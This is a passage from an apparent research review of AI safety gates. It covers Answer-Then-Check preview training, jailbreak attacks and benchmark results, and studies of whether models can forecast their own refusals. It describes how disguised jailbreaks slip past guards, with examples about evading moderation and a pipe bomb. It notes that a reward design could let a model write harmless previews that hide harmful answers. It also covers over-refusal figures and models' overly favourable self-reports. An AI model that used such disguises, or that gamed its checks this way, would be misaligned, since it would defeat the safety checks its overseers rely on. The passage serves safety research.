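Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to respond in three steps. (Despite the similar names, this is a different group from Cai and colleagues, who built the draft-model gate.)

1. The model summarises its intended answer in one to five sentences, even if the request is harmful.
2. It analyses whether the summary violates a safety policy, and names the policy. There are 14 policies, covering subjects such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm.
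3. If it finds no violation, it writes the full answer. Otherwise it writes a one-sentence refusal.

Software strips out the first two parts before the user sees anything.

The method relies on the fact that trying to answer a jailbreak tends to reveal its purpose. A disguise can fool a model that looks only at the request, but the answer must contain the harmful material to be useful to the attacker. In one of the paper's examples, someone posing as a digital marketing researcher asks how people have tried to get sexually explicit photos past Facebook's moderation. The original Llama model began with a partial refusal and then listed eight techniques. The trained model wrote in its preview that the answer would list ways around the moderation system, and flagged this as a violation in its analysis.

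A guard can still miss a harmful answer when it reads the answer itself. In the paper's tests, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 203 of 313 jailbreaks that PAIR had written against GPT-4o-mini. Using Llama Guard 3 as an output guard, which read each jailbreak with its answer, only reduced this number to 168. The count of 203 also came from Llama Guard 3, but for that count it read the answers alongside the original, undisguised requests. The disguise in the prompt evidently misled the guard. A preview may help by restating the answer without the fictional framing, but the model that checks the preview has still read the jailbreak.

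### Making the training examples

Most models refuse harmful requests, so Cao and colleagues generated harmful previews with Dolphin, a 72-billion-parameter model whose developers had left refusals out of its training. They took requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection of 262,000 examples, and added jailbreaks from the programs PAIR, GPTFuzzer (which mutates human-written templates) and PAP (which uses persuasion).

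Dolphin answered the harmful requests and an ordinary Qwen model answered the harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 then labelled the answers, and the researchers kept a harmful request only if its answer was unsafe and a harmless request only if its answer was safe. The Qwen model condensed each answer into a preview, and Llama-3.3-70B wrote the safety analysis with the policies in front of it. A last filter removed analyses that contradicted themselves, for example by finding no violation and still concluding that the preview was unsafe. This left 80,426 examples:

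| | Plain request | Request in the style of a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 12,412 | 22,763 |
| Harmless | 16,179 | 29,072 |

The harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks are meant to teach the model not to refuse just because a request is elaborately framed. In one, an "intergalactic negotiator" with a fear of time asks how to keep meetings short.

The filter discards every harmful request that got a safe answer and every harmless request that got an unsafe one, so the request and preview labels always agree in the remaining data. The paper does not discuss this side effect. The discarded cases, which were common in Hu and colleagues' sample, are where a predictive gate should do better than an input guard. Without them, a model can reproduce every decision in the training data by judging the request and ignoring the preview.

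For 524 requests about self-harm, the training example ends in a supportive reply instead of a refusal, a practice known as safe completion. An external gate that can only pass or block a request cannot offer such a reply. Where the request was disguised, the researchers also showed the plain version to the model that wrote the reply, so that it could respond to the real concern. They then tested the trained models on 153 self-harm jailbreak prompts. Two language-model judges preferred the trained models' replies to a flat refusal in 88% to 95% of comparisons, and to the output of a model behind Llama Guard in 70% to 83%.

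### Results against other defences

Cao and colleagues compared their method with 13 defences but tested only three of them against the full range of attacks. The table shows those three, all with Llama-3.1-8B as the base model. WJ-SFT is the model after ordinary training on all of WildJailbreak, and STAIR-DPO is a version trained to reason about safety. The last row adds reinforcement learning, which strengthens those of the model's own outputs that earn a high reward. The attack figures are averages over plain requests and seven sets of jailbreaks, all based on the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark.

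| Defence | Attack success, judged by Llama Guard 3 | Attack success, judged by HarmBench's classifier | Borderline prompts refused (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 34.7% | 6.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 as output guard | 21.9% | 12.9% | 6.4% |
| WJ-SFT | 28.3% | 15.1% | 5.2% |
| STAIR-DPO | 18.0% | 5.4% | 36.0% |
| Answer-Then-Check | 9.5% | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| Answer-Then-Check with reinforcement learning | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

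Llama Guard 3 also selected the training examples and supplied the safety reward for the reinforcement learning, so the HarmBench column is the fairer comparison. In that column, the basic method leads STAIR-DPO by about one percentage point, down from more than eight. The basic method's advantage is much clearer on harmless prompts. STAIR-DPO refused over a third of the borderline prompts, including a question about how to "kill the lights" in a bedroom.

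Some attacks succeeded more often than the averages suggest. When PAIR attacked the trained model directly, Llama Guard judged that it still succeeded in 30% of cases with the basic method and 3% after reinforcement learning. Training also lowered Llama's average score on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests from 61.9% to 59.8% with the basic method, and to 57.6% with reinforcement learning.

The other ten defences were tested only against PAP and the PAIR prompts written against GPT-4o-mini. The average success rate of these two attacks was 6.7% against the basic method and 0.8% with reinforcement learning. Without any added defence, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 was 10.5%, but the model refused about a quarter of the prompts in OKTest, another set of harmless requests. GPT-4.1 answered harmfully 57% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 65%. All these models date from the spring of 2025, so the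 comparison doesn't show how current ones would perform.

Four of the ten defences used only prompting. An instruction to put safety before helpfulness reduced attack success to 21% for GPT-4.1 and 20% for DeepSeek-V3, but DeepSeek-V3 then refused 19% of XSTest's borderline prompts, up from 5%. Two reasoning models were told to consider whether the user's input violated safety policies, and attacks succeeded 24% of the time against DeepSeek-R1 and 20% against o4-mini. Cao and colleagues conclude that prompting is not enough and that a model needs safety training. But both instructions direct the model to judge the request rather than preview its answer, so the study did not test whether a capable model could run Answer-Then-Check from a prompt.

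Their experiment with smaller training sets makes that omission more important. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on random subsets of the data and tested it on plain requests and three sets of jailbreaks. Training on all 80,000 examples reduced the average attack success rate from 51% to 6%, while 500 examples reduced it to 11% and 100 reduced it to 12%. The model refused 9% of harmless prompts after training on 500 examples and 13% after 100, compared with 6% after the full set and 7% before training. Cao and colleagues say prompting failed because models don't know the safety policies well enough. But a hundred examples can't teach 14 policies in any depth, so the training probably gives the model a habit of using what it already knows. If so, a good prompt might have much of the same effect.

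Another experiment separated the effect of the preview format from that of the variety of attacks in the training data. When Qwen was trained on only the 63,000 examples derived from WildJailbreak, its average attack success rate across all eight conditions was 25%, compared with 35% for WJ-SFT. Adding the examples from PAIR, PAP and GPTFuzzer lowered it to 10%. Training on more kinds of jailbreak therefore contributed at least as much as the preview format.

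### Skipping the preview for ordinary questions

Writing a preview and an analysis delays every answer, by about a third for the Qwen model on mathematics problems. To avoid this, Cao and colleagues made a variant that answers ordinary questions directly. They added 1,000 everyday instructions with plain answers to the training data, from which the model learned when to skip the check.

The variant decides whether a request needs a preview before writing one, so it has only the prompt to judge at the stage where a disguise works best. The results are consistent with disguised requests getting past this check, although the effect is small. For Llama, the attack success rate rose from 10.2% to 14.4% on the PAIR prompts written against GPT-4o-mini, and from 0.6% to 2.9% on DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction. Plain harmful requests showed no such increase.

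### Reasoning about the request instead

Other methods also train a model to think about safety before it answers, but the model thinks about the request rather than an outline of its answer. The best known is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes how it works. A strong reasoning model receives a prompt with the relevant safety policy and writes out its reasoning and a response. The developers then remove the policy text, filter the examples and train the target model on those that remain, so that it learns to recall the policies by itself. Reinforcement learning often follows.

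*ERPO* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) adapted this approach for ordinary chat models. The model was first trained on reasoning that GPT-4o wrote about each request, based on rules for 14 types of risk. A second round of training taught it to rank correct reasoning first, reasoning that starts wrongly but recovers second, and reasoning that ends in the wrong verdict last. This round also taught it to keep its reasoning short for safe requests. One attack starts the model's answer with compliant words. On HarmBench requests, the training cut this attack's success rate against Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 57.5% to 7.5%, and GCG's from 30% to about 6%.

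Thinking about the request is enough when the request itself is dangerous but the danger is hard to see. Feng and colleagues give the example of a question that asks how to make a nerve agent but identifies it only by its chemical notation. Once the model has worked out which compound this is, previewing the answer adds little. A preview should help more when the request is innocent on any reading and only the answer is harmful, as with the thumbscrew prompt in Hu and colleagues' study.

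Cao and colleagues compared Answer-Then-Check with deliberative alignment by building their own version of the latter from the same 80,000 requests, replacing the previews with analyses of the request. On the 313 PAIR prompts written against GPT-4o-mini, their version of deliberative alignment gave 48 harmful answers and Answer-Then-Check gave 32. On PAP's 313 prompts, deliberative alignment gave 14 and Answer-Then-Check gave 10. Both refused 2.8% of the borderline prompts in XSTest.

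This is the best evidence that the preview itself helps, because the requests are the same. But the effect is modest and close to what chance could produce with so few prompts. The unprotected Llama model gave 203 harmful answers to the same PAIR prompts. If the rebuilt version started from that model, as seems likely, reasoning about the request prevented 155 of those answers and previewing the answer prevented another 16.

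Training of this kind does not always change what the model does. Pathmanathan and Huang applied deliberative alignment to six small models, using seven stronger ones as teachers. Unsafe answers still tended to come with safety reasoning, and they resembled the output of the model before this training. Many prompts that drew an unsafe answer drew a safe one on most other attempts. Generating eight answers and picking the one whose hidden state was least like the original model's lowered attack success by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the benchmark. Answer-Then-Check also teaches a small model to imitate text from larger ones, so a sound safety analysis may likewise fail to control the answer that follows.

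### Whether the preview matches the answer

A predictive gate needs a preview that resembles what the model would otherwise have said. Cao and colleagues did not test this directly, but they scored the previews with StrongREJECT's evaluator, which rates text from 0 (harmful) to 1 (harmless). They scored the answers of the two unprotected models in the same way, which allows a rough comparison:

| Requests | Llama's unprotected answers | Qwen's unprotected answers | Previews | Previews after reinforcement learning |
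|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| PAIR (written against GPT-4o-mini) | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| PAP | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| DeepInception | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

On plain harmful requests, the unprotected models nearly always refuse, but the previews often describe a harmful answer. When asked directly how to get explicit photos past Facebook's moderation, the original Llama model declined, while the trained model previewed a step-by-step method. This happens because the previews of harmful answers in the training data all came from Dolphin, so the model learned to write what an uncensored model would say. These previews help identify harmful requests, but they overestimate R(x), the chance that the target model would answer harmfully, much as a susceptible draft model does.

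On jailbreaks the mismatch is reversed, and the previews look safer than the unprotected answers. Brevity probably explains part of this, because a summary leaves out the details that make an answer dangerous. Still, the previews for disguised requests looked more innocent than those for plain ones, which fits poorly with the idea that a disguised request becomes recognizable once the model tries to answer it.

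Some harmful answers got past the check because the preview had not revealed them. Under the three sets of jailbreaks in the table, Answer-Then-Check with Llama produced 44 harmful answers. Cao and colleagues also counted 30 cases in which Llama Guard classified the preview as harmful but the model's own analysis passed it. So at least 14 of the 44 harmful answers, almost a third, followed either a preview that Llama Guard classified as harmless or an analysis that flagged the preview but did not prevent the harmful answer. Llama Guard's errors could account for a few of these.

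A jailbreak that disguises a harmful request can also make the preview look harmless. In one failure, the original request was for ways to make a pipe bomb deadlier. The jailbreak rewrote it as a story about a survivor in a ruined world who wants to improve "an old container" for defence. The preview listed everyday items such as metal mesh and reflective materials, and the analysis found nothing wrong with them. Cao and colleagues say the preview might look safe even to a human.

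Reinforcement learning trains the model to write such previews. For each prompt, the model produces eight outputs, and each earns a reward of up to 1. For a harmful request, a safe preview earns 0.45, a safe final answer another 0.45, and the correct format 0.1. For a harmless request near the borderline, the two safety rewards are 0.225 each, the correct format earns 0.1, and answering without a refusal earns 0.45. For an ordinary question, the model gets 0.5 for skipping the check and 0.5 for not refusing.

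No term compares the preview with the answer. On a harmful request, an output in the correct format can therefore earn the following:

| Preview | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | 0.10 |
| Harmful | Refusal | 0.55 |
| Harmless | Harmful | 0.55 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 1.00 |

In the second row, the gate works as intended. The model honestly previews a harmful answer and then refuses to give it. It gets no more reward for this than in the third row, where the preview hides a harmful answer that the user then receives. The model gets the highest reward for writing a harmless preview and refusing anyway. The instructions also encourage harmless previews, since they tell the model that the preview "should be safe" and that it should then check the question.

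After this training, almost every preview is harmless, as the last column of the earlier table shows, and so is almost every final answer. The model is safer by these measures, but previews that look harmless whatever the request can't be used to detect a harmful answer in advance. The decision to refuse must then depend mostly on something else, presumably the request. Consistent with this, the Qwen model refused 0.8% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks before any of this training, 1.6% after the basic training and 11.2% after reinforcement learning. If refusals depended on the content of the intended answer, the style of these prompts should not have led to more of them.

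Cao and colleagues wanted safe previews so that a company could show them to users without risk. But a model can earn the reward for a safe preview by changing only the preview, regardless of the answer it would go on to give.

In Cao and colleagues' experiments, harmful answers and harmful previews both became rarer, so the results do not show whether this happened. A direct test would make the trained model answer without its check and compare those answers with its previews, before and after reinforcement learning.

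## Asking the model to forecast its own behaviour

Training a model to write previews is a lot of work, and each preview delays the answer. A gate could instead put the user's request inside a question, such as "Would you refuse this?", and act on a one-word reply. If the gate lets the request through, the model receives it in a new conversation, with no memory of the forecast. Such a gate doesn't need a second model or access to the model's internals, so a company could build one around a model it only rents. But the gate is useful only if models can predict what they will do.

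### Training a model to predict itself

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models hypothetical questions about their own output. For example, a model had to name the second character it would write if asked to continue the words "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct forecast is "u". The researchers asked for a property of the output because a model asked for the output itself could ignore the hypothetical and just continue the text. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers compared each answer with what the same model did in a separate conversation under greedy decoding.

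Models that had not been trained to predict their own behaviour did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on sets of prompts it had not seen in training rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

A model could achieve this just by learning patterns in the examples, as any outside observer could. To test for that, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same kind and number of examples of the first model's behaviour:

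| Model whose behaviour is forecast | Its own forecasts | The other model's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one model being more capable. More data did not remove the advantage, as GPT-4o's accuracy in forecasting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The much weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

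The trained models also learned things that were not in their training examples. The examples gave only each model's most likely answer, but Llama's forecasts also reflected the probabilities of its other answers. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A calibrated forecast of the second letter would be "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. On a task of this kind, training on its own behaviour cut Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while the model trained to imitate it had an error of 21.3. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, its forecasts matched the new behaviour (35.4% correct) better than the old (21.7%), although they had not trained it to forecast the new behaviour.

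Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out its answer internally and then identifying the property it was asked about. This would explain why the method works for single words and fails for longer answers. The trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to forecast the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their own response. GPT-4o did not beat that baseline even for the third word of its output. These failures matter more than the successes for a safety gate, which has to judge answers that run to hundreds of words. Refusals may be easier to forecast, since a model's first few words often show whether it will refuse.

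The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own reaction correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's reaction correctly 76.5% of the time. Many models tend to abandon answers when questioned, which may be why an outsider can predict it. Refusing harmful requests is also a shared behaviour, because developers train almost every model to do it.

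### Forecasting refusals

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tests whether four models can predict their own refusals without extra training: GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude Sonnet 4 and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model received 900 prompts, made up of 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, and two paraphrases of each request. Gondil sorted the requests into five levels, from clearly safe (Level 1) through borderline (Level 3) to clearly harmful (Level 5).

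Each model first received a request and predicted whether it would refuse. It also rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and assessed how harmful the request was. It then received the same request in a fresh conversation, and an automated classifier labelled its response as a refusal or an answer. Partial refusals counted as refusals.

Accuracy depends on two things, how well a model distinguishes the requests it will refuse from those it will answer, and which of the two it tends to predict when in doubt. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to analyse perception, separates them. A hit is a refusal that the model predicted. A false alarm is a predicted refusal that did not happen. The sensitivity d′ and the criterion c are:

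d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.95) ≈ 1.645 and z(0.05) ≈ −1.645. A model that predicts 95% of its refusals and raises a false alarm on 5% of the requests it answers has d′ = 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29 and c = 0, meaning high sensitivity and no bias. With 99% hits and 20% false alarms, d′ is almost as high, at 3.17, but c is −0.74. A negative c means the model predicts refusal too readily. If it refuses one request in ten, the bias lowers its accuracy from 95% to 82%.

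| Model | Accuracy | d′ | c | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | +0.33 | Towards predicting an answer |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 | Towards predicting refusal |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | +0.18 | Slightly towards predicting an answer |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 | Strongly towards predicting refusal |

Llama has the lowest accuracy despite a sensitivity similar to that of the Claude models, because it often predicts that it will refuse requests that it then answers. A gate's developers could partly correct a consistent bias like this by requiring stronger evidence before they accept a forecast of refusal, but that would not correct low sensitivity.

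The results look worse when Gondil groups the requests by how often the model refused their different wordings:

| Share of wordings refused | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 98.8% | 93.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–40% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| 60–80% | 78.8% | 75.0% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| 80–100% | 96.5% | 100% | 95.8% | 98.9% |

The two middle rows cover requests for which the model refused one or two of the three wordings. Someone who knew which row a request belonged to, and always predicted the more common outcome, would be right two times in three. GPT-5.2's forecasts are hardly better than that and Llama's are no better, while the Claude models' are about ten points better. This is a demanding comparison because the models did not know the row, but their forecasts are little help in identifying which wording of a request will get through,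 which is what attackers look for.

With three wordings per request, Gondil could only measure refusal rates of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. This design explains why almost no request had a rate between 40% and 60%, which Gondil takes as evidence that models are rarely in real doubt. Finding out how often a model is close to even odds would require many more samples of each wording.

The measured accuracy of these forecasts depends heavily on what counts as a refusal. Claude and GPT models often decline one part of a request and help with another. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while accuracy stayed at about 80% for Llama, which seldom refuses in part. A forecast of refusal from GPT-5.2 therefore often means only that the model will decline at least part of the request, without indicating what help it will give.

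### Acting on stated confidence

A gate can act on only the confident forecasts and send the rest to a human reviewer or a slower check. This is called routing. Sonnet 4.5 gave the top confidence score to 85.4% of its forecasts, and 98.3% of those were correct.

| Model | Accuracy overall | Share of forecasts at top confidence | Accuracy at top confidence | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
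| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 85.4% | 98.3% | about 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 65.2% | 96.4% | about 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 87.0% | 89.8% | about 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 79.1% | 76.3% | about 94% |

Routing less confident forecasts to a reviewer works well for Sonnet 4.5. In 1,000 requests like Gondil's, the reviewer would check 146 forecasts and find about 28 of the 43 wrong ones. GPT-5.2's confidence is much less useful, because 80% of its wrong forecasts have the top confidence score. Llama's less confident forecasts are more reliable than its more confident ones.

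Gondil attributes Llama's failure to poor calibration and recommends recalibrating overconfident models before relying on routing. But routing depends mainly on whether the score ranks cases correctly, and recalibration usually changes the scores without changing their order. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, notes that a routing score need not be a calibrated probability as long as stricter thresholds remove the riskier cases first. In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026), which studied groups of models that solve problems together, recalibrating one model's confidence on mathematics problems cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.278 to 0.008. The paper still concludes that recalibration "cannot create a missing routing signal". With Gemma models, choosing the most confident answer was 5.6 and 11.2 percentage points worse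 than choosing at random.

Stated confidence tends to carry some information. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that a Claude Sonnet model was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time. The figure for a Gemini model was 68%, and chance would give 50%. Barkan (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. Most did better than chance, but all were overconfident, and several became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. Sonnet 4.5's results on refusals are unusually good by comparison, so a developer should not expect the same from another model without testing it.

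### Whether a forecast draws on self-knowledge

High accuracy does not show that a model has self-knowledge. Someone who has never used Sonnet 4.5 could predict that it will explain the history of gunpowder and refuse to help build a bomb, and another model could predict the same from the prompt. Gondil did not ask one model to forecast another's refusals, so the results don't show whether the accuracy comes from self-knowledge or from general knowledge of what AI models refuse.

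The study's figures suggest that such a general sense would be enough for fairly accurate forecasts. Gondil reports a refusal rate of 0.3% for Level 3 requests and 57% for Level 4. If models also answer nearly everything at Levels 1 and 2 and refuse nearly everything at Level 5, a rule that predicts refusal for Levels 4 and 5 and an answer for the rest would be right about 93% of the time without consulting any model. This equals Sonnet 4's accuracy and beats GPT-5.2's and Llama's. The rule's accuracy would vary from model to model, and someone has to assign the levels, but a classifier that reads only the prompt can learn to assign them.

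Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They define introspection as a process that gives information about a model's internal states more reliably than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They compare a weaker standard to showing a patient a thermometer and asking whether he has a fever. The patient may answer correctly, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer.

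One experiment tested whether language models can report their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their sampling is. Two GPT and two Gemini models wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always reported a high temperature when prompted for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when prompted for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The researchers then had the other models judge the same sentences. The self-reports were no more accurate than chance or the other models' guesses.

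Song and colleagues' standard suits gates because it considers the resources a forecast requires. An operator can use a correct forecast whether or not it counts as introspection. But if an outsider can forecast equally well from the prompt, a small classifier can replace the question to the target model. The forecasts would then also fail where the target answers differently from other models. Mishra and colleagues found many cases in which only one of seven models gave a harmful answer.

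*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that one model may predict itself better than a second model does simply because the two were trained differently, which is a problem for Binder and colleagues' comparison. It tested 21 open models and found no evidence that a model predicts itself better than a nearly identical model does. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which a model learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from its own hidden states. A simple classifier that saw only the input words did as well or better. When the labels were no longer connected to the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

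*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports the largest test with such controls. It covered 12 model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure, breaking rules and giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer. For each evaluation, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model behaved in a certain way under different conditions, then asked for forecasts of those rates. A correlation of 1 between the forecasts and the real rates would mean that they rose and fell together exactly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

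| Source of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

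Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general, and looking at what other models had done worked much better than either. Larger models were not clearly better at predicting themselves. The self-reports were also too favourable. On behaviours where a high rate is harmful, the models' estimates from a description were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted for every school subject that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure.

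These forecasts were of rates over many prompts, while a gate needs a forecast for a single prompt. Blandfort and Pawar think the single-prompt case may be easier. A model reading a prompt may already represent something about its answer, and training could teach it to report this, but no single pass contains its average behaviour over hundreds of prompts. The negative results don't rule out useful forecasts for a gate, but they do make a model's general assurances about its own conduct nearly useless as evidence.

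Some studies find an advantage for self-prediction. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested models without special training on tasks such as predicting a specified word, from the first to the tenth, of their own answer. Accuracy on that task ranged from 38% to 60%, and across all tasks the models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). GPT-5.2 could also partly predict which of two options it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. Its forecasts were closer to those eventual choices than its immediate answers were. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour more than explanations from other model families did, even when the other models were stronger. By contrast, *The Quine Test* (2026) matched the information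 and prompt given to the model and to an outside observer, and found no detectable difference between their descriptions.

A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that self-access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that a model may predict itself well because it applies the same learned concepts to the forecast as to the answer, without observing its own processing. This explanation fits most of the positive results. Forecasts made this way would be good enough for a gate on ordinary prompts, but there would be no reason to expect them to warn of something unusual happening inside the model.

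### Detecting interference with internal states

Other research tests whether models can notice such unusual internal events. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added a vector representing a concept, such as "bread", to a model's hidden states and asked whether it detected an injected thought. At a moderate injection strength, Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 10.8% of the trials with an injection and in none of those without. When the researchers removed the direction in the hidden states associated with refusing, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. Training a model to refuse, which often includes training it to deny having thoughts, thus seems to suppress some accurate reports.

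The researchers traced the effect to two groups of internal features. One group produces a "no" by default, and the other responds to the disturbance and suppresses the first. The ability was absent before the model was trained to prefer some answers over others. A model trained only to imitate good answers reported injections whether or not there were any.

Singh and colleagues doubt that this amounts to self-monitoring. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, with no change to its hidden states. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two cases. The models may only be detecting that something is odd. A gate could use such a signal, since many jailbreaks are odd, but none of these studies tested it on jailbreaks. Detecting a disturbance is also a different task from forecasting an answer.

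### Training models to give better forecasts

A model's account of its own refusals can be badly wrong before training. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to describe how it handles various categories of request, such as those that encourage discrimination. A Gemini model then used each description to write new requests that Llama should refuse or answer if the description was accurate. Llama refused only 36% of the requests it should have refused.

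Pres and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for describing its own behaviour accurately. Afterwards the model refused 92% of the requests that its descriptions ruled out and answered 99% of those they allowed. When they instead trained the behaviour to match the descriptions, the success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, but refusals of ordinary chat requests rose from 1% to 10%. The training needed safeguards against vague descriptions, because one such as "be safe" is consistent with almost any behaviour. Pres and colleagues did not test adversarial prompts, and they expect the method to miss rare behaviours.

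Forecasts can also go out of date when developers update the model. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to make choices for fictional characters with hidden preferences, such as Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine. They then asked it how much weight each character gives to factors such as noise and price. Early in training, the model's choices already correlated at 0.82 with the preferences it was meant to learn, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After three times as much training, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The reports became accurate long after the behaviour had changed, and in smaller Qwen models trained the same way, the reports never became accurate.

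Training a model to forecast its own behaviour can change that behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, that behaviour shifted, so the improved forecasts partly described how the models had behaved before training. A developer who uses forecasts in a gate would therefore have to measure their accuracy again after every update, including updates meant to improve the forecasts.

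### What a gate can do with a forecast

A gate that blocks a request whenever the model predicts that it will refuse adds almost nothing to safety. If the prediction is right, the model would have refused anyway, so the gate only saves computation. If it is wrong, the gate blocks a request that the model would have answered, which improves safety only if the answer would have been harmful. The gate also lets through jailbreaks that the model correctly predicts it will answer.

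The risk R(x) depends on the content of the answer as well as on whether there is one. Leaving partial refusals aside:

R(x) = P(the model answers) × P(the answer is harmful, if the model answers)

Two requests can have the same refusal forecast but very different risks of harm. Suppose a model is 95% likely to answer both a request for a soup recipe and a disguised request for a poison recipe. If one soup recipe in a thousand would be harmful and nine poison recipes in ten, the risks of a harmful answer are about 0.001 and 0.86. Hu and colleagues' thumbscrew prompt is a real example of this problem, since a model could have correctly predicted that it would answer without giving any hint of the violent detail.

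To be useful, a gate has to combine the forecast with an estimate of harm, and block requests that look harmful and that the model expects to answer. Gondil's procedure collects both, because each model also rates how harmful the request is. But the forecasts are least reliable on these requests. Sonnet 4's forecasts were wrong for 20.7% of Level 4 requests, which Gondil describes as likely harmful, compared with 9.0% at Level 3. Across the study, the model's harm rating was the best predictor of an error, although the correlation was modest (0.27).

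In 60 of Sonnet 4's 63 wrong forecasts, the model predicted a refusal but then answered. A gate that let suspicious requests through when the model expected to refuse them would have been wrong in all 60 cases. Many of these requests were probably harmless, so fewer than 60 of the answers would have been harmful, but a bias towards this kind of error is dangerous for such a gate. GPT-5.2's errors were more evenly divided, with 45 of 100 being predicted refusals that ended in an answer.

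An operator could ask the model directly whether its answer would contain usable instructions for causing harm. None of these studies tested that question, and the failures Binder and colleagues found with reviews and stories suggest that models would have difficulty answering it without writing something out first. Blandfort and Pawar got equally accurate but less flattering forecasts by asking about AI agents in general, so the operator might word the question that way. However, the reply would then describe a typical model rather than the one being checked.

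That difference is critical for jailbreaks, because a forecast based on how AI models normally behave will tend to predict a refusal even when the jailbreak works. Gondil tested no jailbreaks, and the 98.3% accuracy of Sonnet 4.5's most confident forecasts comes from requests that were not written to mislead it.

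## Reading the coming answer from the model's internal state

A model's hidden states may contain information about its coming answer even when prompting the model doesn't reveal it. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prompted models to estimate how long their answers would be, and most of the estimates had little relation to the real lengths. Before the models had produced any of the answer, probes (small classifiers that read hidden states) predicted its length much more accurately than the models' own estimates did. A gate can therefore use a probe instead of prompting the model for a prediction.

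### How a probe makes a prediction

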